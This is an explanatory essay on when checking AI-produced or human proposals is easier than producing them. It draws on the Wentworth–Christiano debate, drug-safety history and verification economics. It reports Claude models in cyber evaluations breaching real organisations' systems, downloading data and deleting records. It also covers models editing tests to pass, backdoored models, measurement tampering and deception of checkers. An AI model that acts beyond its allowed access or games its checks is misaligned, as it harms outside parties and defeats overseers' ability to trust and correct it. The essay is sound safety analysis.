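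Wentworth answered that some of the qualities that matter are hard to check. A chair may feel comfortable in the shop but cause a sore neck months later, and its owner may never realize that the chair is to blame. He agreed that people can successfully delegate whatever they can check, so the qualities they cannot check become the main obstacle.

Wentworth's example of a contractor's code is a stronger challenge, because there the customer could have done the work himself. Suppose he pays someone to write part of an app in C. In principle, he could use formal verification to check that the code does what he wants and has no security holes. In practice, he says, stating what he wants in a formal language would take at least as much work as writing the code, and a security expert would still distrust the assumptions behind the proof. If he wants that degree of assurance, checking the code may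 take as much work as writing it.

Checking a proposal against a lower standard is usually easier than producing one. One commenter, a programmer describing their own work, wrote that they could check a colleague's finished feature against the request much faster than they could have built it. But they often could not tell whether it was the right feature to request without knowing the plan for the whole project, and judging that plan required a view about where the company should be going.

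Checking a proposal can also require first learning how to check it. In a discussion of Leike's post *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), one commenter said that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, may have taken about a tenth of the effort that people had spent learning what makes an encryption system secure, and that there is still no proof that AES is secure. Christiano maintained that recognising a good encryption system is clearly easier than inventing one. Both can be right, since he was comparing the two tasks for someone who already has the background knowledge. Checking takes much more effort for someone who has to acquire that knowledge first.

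### Whether Wentworth describes Christiano's view correctly

Wentworth's best guess is that Christiano thinks checking is generally easy. Mark Xu, a colleague of Christiano's, disagreed in the comments. Xu said that Christiano does not believe checking is easy in general or that delegation always works, and that Christiano thinks it is hard, for example, to verify whether a job candidate is any good.

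Christiano's own comments support Xu. In the 2022 discussion, he distinguished "recognition is not trivial" from "recognition is as hard as generation" and rejected only the second. He also wrote that checking is not easier in plenty of cases. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of AI models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

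Wentworth's practical argument does not depend on the characterisation. He says that a single quality that is essential to safety and hard to check, such as whether an AI system is strategically deceiving people, is enough to block the delegation of safety work on that system. Answering him requires showing that people can check that quality or establish it in another way, not just that checking is easier on average.

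### What an imperfect checker achieves

In the 2022 discussion, Christiano summarized the opposing view as the claim that checking a proposal is no easier than producing one "until you get basically perfect at it". He thought this was obviously wrong. Wentworth agreed that the claim sounded like the crux of their disagreement. A calculation shows when the claim is true.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 proposals are good and the checker accepts all 100. If 5 per cent of the 9,900 bad ones also pass, the checker accepts 495 bad proposals, and only about 17 per cent of the 595 accepted proposals are good. If 0.1 per cent of the bad ones pass, it accepts about 10 of them, and about 91 per cent of the accepted proposals are good.

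If a share *g* of proposals are good, and the check passes all of these and a share *f* of the bad ones, the share of accepted proposals that are good is *g* / (*g* + (1 − *g*)*f*). The effect is easier to see in odds. Before the check, the odds that a proposal is good are 1 to 99. The check multiplies those odds by 1/*f*, which is 20 for the weaker checker and 1,000 for the stronger one. Even a checker that passes half of the bad proposals doubles the odds, so a checker doesn't have to be nearly perfect to be useful.

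If the checker accepts 495 bad proposals for every 100 good ones, using an accepted proposal is worthwhile on average only if the gain from a good one is at least about five times the loss from a bad one. That many bad proposals may be acceptable for ideas that someone will test with little effort, but not for a plan that people can carry out only once. The checker has to be more accurate when good proposals are rarer. To make 99 per cent of accepted proposals good, it has to reduce *f* to about 0.01 per cent here, whereas 1 per cent would be enough if half of the original proposals were good.

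False rejections matter much less here because, as Leike pointed out, people can make up for them by using more computing power to generate proposals. Suppose a strict checker accepts only 10 per cent of the good proposals and 0.01 per cent of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 it accepts 10 good proposals and about one bad one, so 91 per cent are again good, but it takes ten times as many proposals to get each good one accepted. Leike doubted that unaided people could reliably avoid accepting bad research on AI alignment, but was fairly optimistic about people with AI assistance.

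### When the maker searches for whatever passes

The calculation above treats the bad proposals as a fixed batch, but drawing more proposals from the same source would not change the result. The weaker checker would accept more proposals, and 17 per cent of those it accepted would still be good.

The share of passing proposals that are good falls if makers search for versions that pass. Suppose that whenever the checker rejects a bad proposal, its maker rewrites the presentation without fixing the fault and resubmits it. If each version has an independent chance *f* of passing, the share of bad proposals that pass within *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵏ*. The good proposals still pass at the first attempt.

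| Attempts allowed for each bad proposal | Share of accepted proposals that are good, if 5% of bad versions pass | Share that are good, if 0.1% of bad versions pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 91% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 50% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 17% |

After 50 attempts, the stronger checker does no better than the weaker one did at the first attempt. The weaker checker is almost useless by then, because the proposals it accepts are good barely more often than the 1 per cent that were good before any checking. Real attempts are not independent. A reviewer who has found a fault will probably look for it in the next version, which slows the maker down. But a maker who learns from each rejection can do better than chance.

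Whether Christiano's advice to ask again is safe therefore depends on whether the maker finds it easier to repair a fault or to hide it. If the maker responds to each rejection with a completely new proposal from the original source, 17 per cent of the proposals that eventually pass are good, however many rounds it takes. If the maker only disguises the old fault, the share falls towards 1 per cent. In the 2022 discussion, Christiano accepted that fooling the checker is obviously easier than doing good work in a short evaluation, but he expected this to reverse quite quickly as evaluations get longer and well-informed critics point out flaws.

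Wentworth thought fooling the checker would remain easier, and offered a counting argument. Among all possible ten-page documents, those that merely look like good alignment proposals must exponentially outnumber those that also are good. A commenter illustrated this with 2²⁰⁰ documents that look promising to a reviewer and 2¹⁰⁰ that are correct. If an AI system picked at random from the promising ones, a second check that let through only one bad document in a billion would still leave about 2¹⁷⁰ bad documents, far more than the 2¹⁰⁰ correct ones. In this example, the claim that checking helps little until it is nearly perfect is true for practical purposes.

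But nobody picks proposals at random from all persuasive documents. Christiano objected that the argument applies equally to human authors, and that its conclusion is the same however clever the reviewer is. Wentworth replied that people writing their own proposals can see how they reached them, so they have reason to trust the process as well as the output. An AI system might think so differently from people that it would find it easier to fake a line of reasoning they can follow than to use one. Wentworth's reply concedes the question depends on the share of a particular maker's proposals that are likely to be good, rather than on the count of possible documents, and estimating that share requires knowledge of the maker.

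### Which problems, and which makers

If a problem has an exact specification and a sound checker, a maker who searches for a bad proposal that passes won't find one, whatever their motives. Claims about particular software faults come close to meeting this standard, because the person who reports a weakness can demonstrate it.

For most other work, checking is usually easier than producing as long as doing the work well is the easiest way to pass. Christiano gives the example of computer hardware. A firm that tries only to make chips that customers will find useful generally ends up making useful chips, because customers run their own programs on them and it would be harder to make a useless chip that passes those tests than to make a good one. The argument is much weaker for a chip that works well but also contains a deliberate security hole, since its maker can do all the work that customers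 test and then add the hole. If the maker wants to do this and knows how the checker works, ordinary inspection may be harder than building the chip oneself.

Checking can also fail without an adversary, when the checker does not know what to look for. Wentworth thinks checking is easy in mathematics and physics only where people have already found precise concepts to check against. Christiano replied that people can recognise such concepts more easily than they can invent them. That is plausible, but it does not help if nobody has yet offered the checker the right concept. The refrigerator buyer lacks such concepts, and the manufacturer has merely put its effort into the features that customers notice. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* observed that engineers discovered what was wrong with zeppelins and supersonic airliners only by building them and putting them into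 service.

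## What can be learned by carrying a proposal out?

Carrying out a proposal can reveal faults that nobody knew to look for, as flying zeppelins did. It can also cause the harm that the check was supposed to prevent. A trial is an adequate check when four conditions hold:

- Each use of the proposal can do only a limited amount of harm.
- Someone notices when it fails.
- People can tell that the proposal caused the failure.
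- They can stop using the proposal, or reverse its effects, before the damage becomes too large.

Suppose a company lets a new program approve 10,000 transactions a day. The program gets 0.1 per cent of them wrong, and each mistake costs $50, so the company loses $500 a day until it notices the problem and switches the program off. If that takes 30 days rather than one, it loses $15,000 rather than $500.

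The average loss alone does not show that a trial is safe. Imagine a second program that makes no small mistakes, but each day has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake that costs $500,000. Its average loss is also $500 a day. But a 30-day trial has a 97 per cent chance of showing nothing wrong, and the first failure could bankrupt the company.

### Low-stakes decisions

Christiano calls the safer kind of situation *low-stakes* in *Low stakes alignment* (2021). A situation is low-stakes if no handful of decisions matters much, so that people care only about how a system behaves on average over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

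In a low-stakes situation, developers do not have to foresee every difficult case. When conditions change, an AI system may behave badly for a while, but its mistakes do little harm and the developers can retrain it on the new cases. This works only if AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or take resources away from people, since either would prevent the correction.

The formal definition uses two quantities. The first, *ρ*, is the most that a single decision can change the overall outcome if every later decision is a good one. The second, the *latency* *k*, is the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results of a given decision. The system can therefore do at most *ρk* damage before retraining. Christiano's goal is that over *T* decisions, the system should fall short of a well-behaved one by no more than a constant times *ρk*√*T*.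 If *T* becomes 100 times larger, this limit becomes only 10 times larger, so the permitted loss per decision falls to a tenth of what it was.

In the transactions example, *ρ* is $50 and *k* is 300,000, the number of transactions in 30 days, so *ρk* is $15 million. The company lost only $15,000 because 99.9 per cent of the transactions were fine. It would presumably notice much sooner if every transaction went wrong, but a company that cannot afford to lose $15 million is relying on noticing in time.

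Mathematicians can prove a limit of this form for some simple kinds of learning system. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks, but has no proof. The argument also assumes that developers can score each decision correctly. Low stakes limit the harm and allow time to respond, but someone still has to recognise the failures. Christiano accepts that the result could be very dangerous if nobody can. Even when every large change takes thousands of small steps, things could gradually get much worse if people do not understand the steps.

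One commenter on the post later argued that existing training methods mostly solve the low-stakes problem. That seems too optimistic while AI systems still engage in reward hacking, which exploits mistakes in the scoring.

### What a clean trial proves

If a proposal fails with probability *p* on each use, and the uses are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. This chance falls below 5 per cent when *p* exceeds about 3/*n*, so after *n* uses with no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

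Suppose the proposal is a drug that seriously harms 1 person in 10,000. The chance that nobody in a trial of 3,000 people suffers this harm is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74 per cent. That result would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate of harm is below about 1 in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, it will harm about 100 of them. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case beforehand, the company would need a trial with about 30,000 people.

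One case may not be enough to show that a drug caused harm, because many harms also happen for other reasons. If the drug causes a condition that people almost never get otherwise, a doctor may suspect the drug after a few cases. If it causes heart attacks, investigators have to show that people who take it have them more often than similar people who do not, which requires many cases in each group.

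The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the trial resembles later use. A program that passes 3,000 tests on nearly identical inputs has not passed 3,000 independent tests. A maker who knows about the trial may also be able to keep failures out of it. Daniel Ziegler, who led a team at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that a deceptive AI system might misbehave at random, but so rarely that it would probably never do so during training. A system that misbehaves once in a million actions has a 99 per cent chance of not misbehaving in 10,000 test actions, but would misbehave about 10 times in 10 million actions of real use.

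### Rofecoxib, from approval to withdrawal

The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, shows how long it can take to connect a common harm to its cause. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in May 1999. It was attractive because it caused fewer stomach ulcers than older painkillers. Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, told the US Senate in 2004 that the data available at approval covered about 5,000 patients on the drug and did not show an increased risk of heart attack or stroke.

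Graham (2004), who worked in the FDA's drug safety office, gave the same Senate committee a different account in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*. He said that one Merck study before approval had found nearly seven times the usual risk of heart attack. Both statements could be true, since an effect in one study may not show in the combined data.

A clearer warning came in 2000 from VIGOR, a trial with about 8,000 arthritis patients. Patients who took a high dose of rofecoxib had several times as many heart attacks as those who took naproxen, an older painkiller. According to CMAJ, the journal of the Canadian Medical Association, the published ratio was 4.25, and it rises to 5 when three heart attacks left out of the published article are included. Merck said these three happened after the trial's cut-off date.

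Patients taking rofecoxib in the VIGOR trial had five times as many heart attacks as those taking naproxen, but the researchers could not be sure why. The trial had no placebo group, because patients with untreated arthritis would have been in too much pain to stay in it. Rofecoxib might have been causing heart attacks, or naproxen might have been preventing them. Merck favoured the second explanation. To account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 80 per cent of heart attacks. Graham testified that a 2002 study found that naproxen had no effect on heart attack risk.

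In April 2002 the FDA added the VIGOR results to the drug's label. Graham said that the change did not affect how often doctors prescribed the high dose. Kweder said that studies of patient records had given conflicting results, and that long-term trials with a placebo group offered the best chance of settling the question.

The APPROVe trial, which Merck had begun to find out whether rofecoxib prevents growths in the bowel, settled it. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports that the researchers recruited 2,586 people who had already had such a growth removed. They randomly assigned 1,287 to take 25 milligrams of rofecoxib a day and 1,299 to take an identical-looking placebo, for three years. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which. Committees of outside experts,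 who also did not know, decided which reported illnesses counted as *thrombotic events*, mainly heart attacks, strokes and other illnesses involving blood clots.

| | Rofecoxib | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,287 | 1,299 |
| Patients with a confirmed thrombotic event | 46 | 26 |
| Events per 100 patients per year | 1.50 | 0.78 |

The risk on rofecoxib was 1.92 times the risk on placebo, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.11. The trial's safety board recommended stopping, and Merck ended the trial and withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004. By then people had been using it for more than five years, and more than four years had passed since the VIGOR results.

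APPROVe found about one extra event for every 140 people who took the drug for a year. No doctor with a few dozen patients on rofecoxib could have recognised that, since patients of that age have heart attacks anyway. Even a moderately large trial could have missed it. If 1,000 people had taken rofecoxib for six months and another 1,000 had taken a placebo, the same rates would have produced seven or eight events in the rofecoxib group and about four in the placebo group, a gap that often arises by chance. But if a million people had taken the drug for a year, those rates would have produced about 7,200 extra events.

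Estimates of the actual harm vary widely. Graham's own study of patient records put the number of additional heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths at nearly 28,000, a figure he called extremely conservative. When he applied the risks from VIGOR and APPROVe to the number of Americans taking the drug, he got 88,000 to 139,000.

Bresalier and colleagues originally reported that the increased risk appeared only after 18 months. Few patients had had an event by then, so the absence of a clear difference was weak evidence that short courses were safe. The New England Journal of Medicine corrected the article in 2006, and its statistical consultant said the data could not show that a shorter course was safe, according to NEJM Clinician (2006). The trial's final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), counted a slightly different set of events. It found 59 in the rofecoxib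 group and 34 in the placebo group, and the difference in risk did not change much over time. The results were compatible with a risk that began early and lasted for a year after patients stopped taking the drug.

Graham blamed much of the delay on the standard of proof. The FDA normally approves a drug only if a study shows with 95 per cent confidence that it works, which protects patients from useless drugs. Graham said the agency demanded the same confidence before it would accept that a drug already on the market was dangerous, a standard that favours keeping the drug on sale. Kweder argued that the FDA had been vigilant because it had required the long-term trials to monitor heart risks. Those trials did produce the decisive evidence, but millions of people kept taking the drug while the FDA waited for it.

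### Work that people can judge later, and work that they never can

The risk from rofecoxib was hard to establish in 1999, but a large enough trial could do it. Similarly, a forecast that a product will sell 10,000 units by June can't be checked in January, but anyone with the sales figures can check it in June.

One outcome is not enough to judge a probability forecast. If a forecaster gives rain a 70 per cent chance and it stays dry, the forecast may still have been reasonable. A checker can instead score many forecasts. One common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

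This method rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70 per cent and reports it expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If they claim to be certain instead, their expected score is 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30, which is worse.

A strategy memo is harder to judge than a forecast, but it usually contains forecasts. A memo that recommends opening a shop in another city may predict how many customers will come and how competitors will respond. After six months, the company can see whether those predictions were right, but not what would have happened if it had stayed out or opened a shop somewhere else. The shop may do well because the economy is growing, or do badly and still be better than the alternative. If the company rejects the memo, it may learn nothing about whether the advice was good.

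The delay also determines how many mistakes people can make before they learn from the first. If a company adopts a new strategy memo every month and each takes two years to judge, it will have adopted 24 before it knows how the first turned out. This is the same problem as high latency in Christiano's low-stakes setting.

Filan's example is a robot that becomes chief executive of Amazon. The board wants to reward decisions that increase long-run profit, but it has to judge them years before it can know their effect. Ziegler thought people could evaluate many such decisions reasonably well if they could look many years ahead and nobody was trying to exploit the evaluation, but usually neither condition holds.

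Waiting does not help with some questions. Experts may disagree about whether a philosophical argument is sound or a theoretical research programme is worth pursuing, and still disagree ten years later because nothing has happened that would settle the matter. A checker should therefore ask what observation would show that a proposal was bad, and when that observation could be made. If nobody can name such an observation, a trial will not provide the evidence, however long it lasts.

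### How a later check can discourage false claims

People may make different claims when they know those claims can be checked later. In *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017) study a funder with one prize to give and several applicants. Each applicant knows how much good they would do with the prize, but the funder has only their claims. After awarding the prize, the funder learns the truth about the winner and can take away part of the benefit. For example, a college can withdraw the rest of a scholarship from a student who does badly, but the student has already received the first year's money.

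Suppose the funder gives the prize to whoever makes the highest claim, and always punishes a winner who lied. Everyone will still make the highest claim possible. An applicant with little to offer has almost no chance of winning honestly, so the part of the prize left after the punishment is better than nothing. Once weak applicants exaggerate, stronger ones have to exaggerate too. The funder ends up choosing at random, even though it catches every winner who lied.

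The funder can do better by giving honest weak applicants a reasonable chance of winning. If the penalty takes away 60 per cent of the prize, a liar who wins keeps 40 per cent. Honesty is then worthwhile for a weak applicant only if it gives them at least 40 per cent of the chance of winning that they would have by making the highest claim.

When there are many applicants, the best method is a shortlist. The funder sets a threshold and asks applicants whether they are above it. It shortlists everyone who says yes and a random share of those who say no, then draws the winner at random from the shortlist. The funder therefore sometimes knowingly gives the prize to a weak applicant, and it has to do this more often when the penalty is smaller.

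Checking before the decision avoids some of this cost. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2020) studies a decision-maker who can pay to check claims before choosing whether to adopt a policy, and finds that the best rule is to check only the claims that would change the decision. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk point out that the timing of a check would make no essential difference if the funder could always recover the whole prize. A later check is weaker because the winner has usually gained something the funder cannot take back.

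A similar calculation shows how likely detection has to be to deter cheating. Let *G* now stand for what a maker gains by cheating. If the checker catches the maker, the maker loses *G* and pays a penalty *L*. If the chance of detection is *q*, the maker's expected profit from cheating is (1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*. Cheating therefore loses money on average when *q* exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*). If *L* equals *G*, the chance of detection has to exceed 50 per cent. If *L* is a quarter of *G*, it has to exceed 80 per cent. If *L* is zero, so that a caught maker loses only the gain, cheating is profitable on average whenever there is any chance of escaping detection.

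Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, derive a matching formula for a home exam that students mark themselves. The teacher can retest some of them in class. If a student claims a score of *t* and the lowest grade the teacher can give is −*ξ*, the teacher has to retest that student with probability *t*/(*t* + *ξ*) so that someone whose true score is zero gains nothing by lying. If the lowest possible grade is zero, the teacher has to retest everyone who claims a score above zero.

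The teacher can do fewer retests by giving every honest student at least a minimum grade *γ*. The teacher then has to retest a claim *t* above *γ* with probability (*t* − *γ*)/(*t* + *ξ*). If the minimum is 0.6 and the lowest grade for a cheat is zero, the teacher has to retest only a third of the students who claim 0.9. The drawback is that students whose true score is below 0.6 get a better grade than they earned. As with the shortlist, the checker makes honesty worthwhile by being generous to people with little to claim.

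These formulas apply only if the checker can take back the gain. If the maker keeps it, cheating loses money on average only when *qL* is greater than *G*, so cheating is profitable even when detection is certain if the penalty is smaller than the gain. A long delay makes the gain harder to recover, because the maker may have spent the money or left the company.

Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits from 47,000 people over Vioxx, according to The New York Sun's *Key Events in the Saga of Vioxx*. A penalty of that size gives drug companies a strong reason to avoid selling a dangerous drug. But a company that expects to pay only if someone finds evidence of harm also has a reason not to look for it.

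### When the maker is an AI system

The deterrence calculation works for people and firms because they can lose money, a job or a reputation. It is much less clear what an AI system can lose. Its developers can retrain it, restrict it or stop using it, but these are penalties only if the system's goals make it avoid them. A checker can use a firm's prices and costs to estimate what the firm would gain by cheating. Doing the same for an AI system requires knowing its goals, which the checker may be unsure about.

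A system that pursues only its current task may also ignore what happens after the task ends, so a check six months later would not deter it. And a penalty cannot deter a system that expects to take control before anyone can impose it.

Later checks are more useful for correcting AI systems than for deterring them. When investigators find a fault in one copy of a model, its developers can change every copy, whereas fining one dishonest builder does not fix the houses that others have built. Christiano's low-stakes argument relies on this kind of correction, so it requires developers to recognise the fault and have time to retrain the system, but does not require the system to fear a penalty. The deterrence calculation still applies to the company that develops or sells the system.

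### Tests that cause harm

A trial can also harm people while it collects evidence. In APPROVe, 46 people in the rofecoxib group had a thrombotic event, compared with about 24 expected at the placebo group's rate. The participants had agreed to take part, and a safety board was reviewing the results. People outside a test who are accidentally affected by it have neither protection.

This happened in tests of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. In July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. It reported a fourth incident in September. The instructions in each test told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but an error in setting up the test environment let it reach the internet. In one incident,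 a model downloaded user data from a real company and deleted records.

The testers had assumed that isolation would limit the harm, so they had less reason to watch for effects outside the test. The fourth incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August. An earlier review of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models did, had missed it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Its usual checks before release had not shown that the models might behave this badly.

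Anthropic initially thought the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. After further analysis, it concluded that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and were willing to take harmful actions to complete the task. Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when researchers reran parts of its test with unmistakable evidence that it was on the real internet.

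To study the behaviour safely, Anthropic built a simulated version of the test. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results imply for real systems.

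## Which failures escape both kinds of check?

A bad proposal can pass both an inspection and a trial if the checker doesn't look for its fault and the trial doesn't record it. This happens for at least five reasons, and a remedy for one often doesn't fix another.

### A requirement that nobody stated

In a 2022 essay, Wentworth imagines asking a future AI system to design a cheap, simple fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The generator works as advertised, he shares the plans online, and soon the whole world has clean power. But he never thought to ask whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb, and people eventually discover that they can.

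Nobody in this story lies. The AI system would have answered the question correctly if asked, but it had no reason to raise it. An engineer who checks the design against the specification will find that it meets every requirement, because the specification covers only power, price and ease of construction. A trial will confirm this, but even running a thousand generators for ten years would only strengthen the evidence that they produce electricity, because the danger comes from people who modify them.

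One commenter suggested asking the AI system a broader question, such as whether sharing the plans is a good idea. Wentworth replied that people may be unable to check the answer. In his example, a medieval lord's enemy has gunpowder. The lord sees a stranger mixing foul-smelling ingredients in a pit, which looks no more dangerous than a religious ceremony. One adviser says the powder will explode, and another says the ceremony lets people see distant places and find holes in the lord's defences. The advisers can debate each other, but the lord knows too little chemistry to tell who is right. He could make the powder himself, but he would be following instructions he does not understand, from an adviser he cannot trust, for something that might kill him.

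Unlike in the generator case, someone has raised the right question, but the lord still cannot answer it by listening to arguments. The example is less convincing as evidence against trials, because a lord who captured some of the powder could have a servant light a pinch from a distance. People can test many other dangers on a small scale too, once they suspect them. But the lord has to know that a pinch is a safe amount, and he may have only the adviser's word for that. Consulting an expert may not help either. Wentworth thinks people outside a field often cannot tell its good experts from its bad ones.

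### Harm that is slow and spread thin

In 1921, engineers at General Motors discovered that a lead compound stopped petrol engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923. Wentworth uses it as an example of a product whose harm no laboratory test would have revealed, because the test would have had to run for decades on a large scale.

After several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, the US Surgeon General appointed a committee to study the risk to everyone else. Its doctors examined about 250 men, mainly drivers and garage workers, and found no clear case of lead poisoning caused by the petrol. In 1926 the committee reported that there were no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer and wider use might reveal harm that its study could not.

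Strong evidence about low doses took another half-century to emerge. Between 1976 and 1980, as Americans used less leaded petrol, the average level of lead in their blood fell by about 37 per cent. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues combined data on 1,333 children from seven long-term studies and estimated that children with 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood scored about 4 IQ points lower than children with 2.4 micrograms. Young American children in the late 1970s had averaged about 15 micrograms. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

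A loss of 4 IQ points is too small to notice in one child, but the effect across a population is large. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If every score falls by 4 points, the share of children below 70 rises from about 2.3 to 4.2 per cent, which is about 19,000 more children in every million.

A study comparing about 220 exposed children with 220 similar unexposed children would probably detect a difference of 4 points. Researchers studying rofecoxib could create such a comparison by giving some patients a placebo. But by the middle of the century almost every child in an industrial country was breathing exhaust fumes, so researchers had to compare children with more lead in their blood to those with less. Children with more lead were also often poorer, which made it harder to tell whether lead was the cause.

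Leaded petrol only partly escaped a check of its content. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, and public health scientists objected to the additive in the 1920s. One commenter on Wentworth's essay pointed out that the additive's makers also knew it was harmful and sold it for profit. But nobody could establish from the proposal how much harm very small doses would do. The authorities treated that uncertainty as a reason to allow sales, so part of the failure was their response to the warnings.

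### A fault that waits for a rare condition

Suppose a payment program receives a 128-bit reference number with each transaction. It ignores the spending limit for one particular number and handles every other transaction correctly. A million computers, each testing a billion numbers a second, would need about ten million billion years to try them all, so a trial will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

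A reviewer is more likely to notice such a fault in short code than in a large system, where the condition may depend on several parts of the program. The fault can arise by accident when two parts that work properly on their own fail in a combination nobody expected.

Trained AI models are harder to inspect because their behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, rather than on lines of code that someone wrote. Researchers study hidden conditions in these models by planting a *backdoor*, which makes a model behave normally until its input contains a certain trigger. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, describe a way to detect when a backdoor is active:

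1. The user collects a small set of trusted inputs on which the model behaves normally.
2. The user makes many slight, random changes to the model's parameters, and records how each change affects the model's performance on the trusted inputs.
3. For a new input, the user records how the same changes affect the model's support for the answer it originally gave.
4. If the two records rise and fall together, the model is probably handling the new input in its usual way. If they do not, the user treats the answer as suspicious.

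This works because backdoors that survive testing tend to rely on parameters that normal behaviour hardly uses. A backdoor that relied on the parameters that matter most to normal behaviour would tend to disturb that behaviour, and ordinary tests would probably reveal the problem.

In tests on language models, the method gave a triggered input a more suspicious score than a normal one at least 98 per cent of the time, for several kinds of backdoor. It also worked on models that researchers had trained to disguise their internal activity. But a detector this good may still be hard to use when triggers are very rare. If one input in a million contains the trigger, and the detector flags 90 per cent of those and 1 per cent of normal inputs, it will raise about 11,000 false alarms for each trigger it catches. The detector also has to run while the model is in use, because the fault produces nothing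 to detect until the trigger arrives. Lyons Keenan and colleagues hope that methods developed on planted backdoors will also detect abnormal behaviour that arises naturally, but they have only preliminary evidence for this.

### Measurements that stop tracking the result

A trial is only as reliable as the measurements people use to judge it. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) study cases where an AI system manipulates several measurements to make a bad outcome look good.

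One example is a short computer program containing a "vault" that holds a "diamond". Two characters, a robber and a protector, run code that can change the vault. The program then takes three measurements: how shiny the shiniest object in the vault is, how hard the hardest one is, and whether a printed description of the vault includes the word "Diamond". In one version, the protector alters the vault so that it always reports a diamond's shine and always prints a description that includes a diamond. The robber then takes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard. All three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

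A programmer could discover the theft by reading these few lines, but the research is meant for future systems whose actions are too complicated for people to follow. People would have to judge those systems by the measurements alone. Taking more measurements helps only while it is harder to fake all of them than to produce the real result.

Roger and colleagues created four datasets to test whether a language model's internal activity could reveal the tampering. Each contains some simple cases in which people can be sure that nobody tampered, and many harder ones in which they do not know whether anyone did. The researchers first trained a model to predict the measurements. Because it has to predict faked measurements too, it may have learned to represent what really happened.

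One of their techniques starts from cases where the measurements disagree. If the vault is shiny enough and hard enough but the description does not mention a diamond, someone has probably tried to tamper and partly failed. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise signs of these failed attempts in the model's internal activity, then looked for the same signs in cases where every measurement was positive.

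On the diamond programs, four techniques clearly beat simple alternatives, although the paper gives conflicting accounts of how close they came to a classifier trained on the true answers. On stories about an AI system that might deceive its auditors about its profits, the best technique was far from perfect. On the most realistic task, deciding whether code that passes its tests is correct, the new techniques did worse than the simple alternatives. The researchers wrote the diamond tampering by hand, so success on the diamond programs may depend on patterns that real tampering would lack.

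*HACKTRACE* (2026) reports results for AI models that do the tampering themselves, by editing the tests for code they were asked to write. In an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, 2,506 of the 2,529 shortcuts in the evaluation involved tampering with tests. The paper's main detector scored 0.987, where 1 is perfect. A simpler classifier based on features of the files scored 0.995, and just checking whether the model had changed the test file scored 0.942. Tampering is easy to detect when it leaves evidence in a file the checker can examine, but the result is less encouraging about a system that can interfere with a measurement without leaving such evidence.

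### Checkers that share the maker's errors

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of bad proposals. If their errors are independent, only 1 per cent of bad proposals will get past both. Now suppose instead that 8 per cent of bad proposals contain a fault that neither reviewer can recognise, because both learned the subject from the same mistaken textbook. Each also independently misses about 2.2 per cent of the rest. Each reviewer still misses 10 per cent overall, but slightly more than 8 per cent get past both. Adding more reviewers who learned from the same book would not bring the figure below 8 per cent.

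With the same numbers, the second approval adds little evidence that a proposal is good. If both reviewers pass every good proposal, the first approval multiplies the odds that a proposal is good by 10. An independent second approval would do the same, but this one multiplies them by only about 1.2.

The problem is especially relevant when AI systems check each other's work, since developers often train them on similar data. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that firms will be tempted to use AI as a checker because the cost of producing work is falling much faster than the cost of human checking. They warn that this creates false confidence, because AI systems tend to have the same blind spots. The paper is theoretical, so it explains the temptation better than it establishes how often AI systems make the same mistakes.

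A software experiment provides direct evidence that people who work separately don't always make independent errors. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported on 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately from the same specification. They ran each program on a million test cases. Several programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, apparently because some parts of the problem were difficult for everyone.

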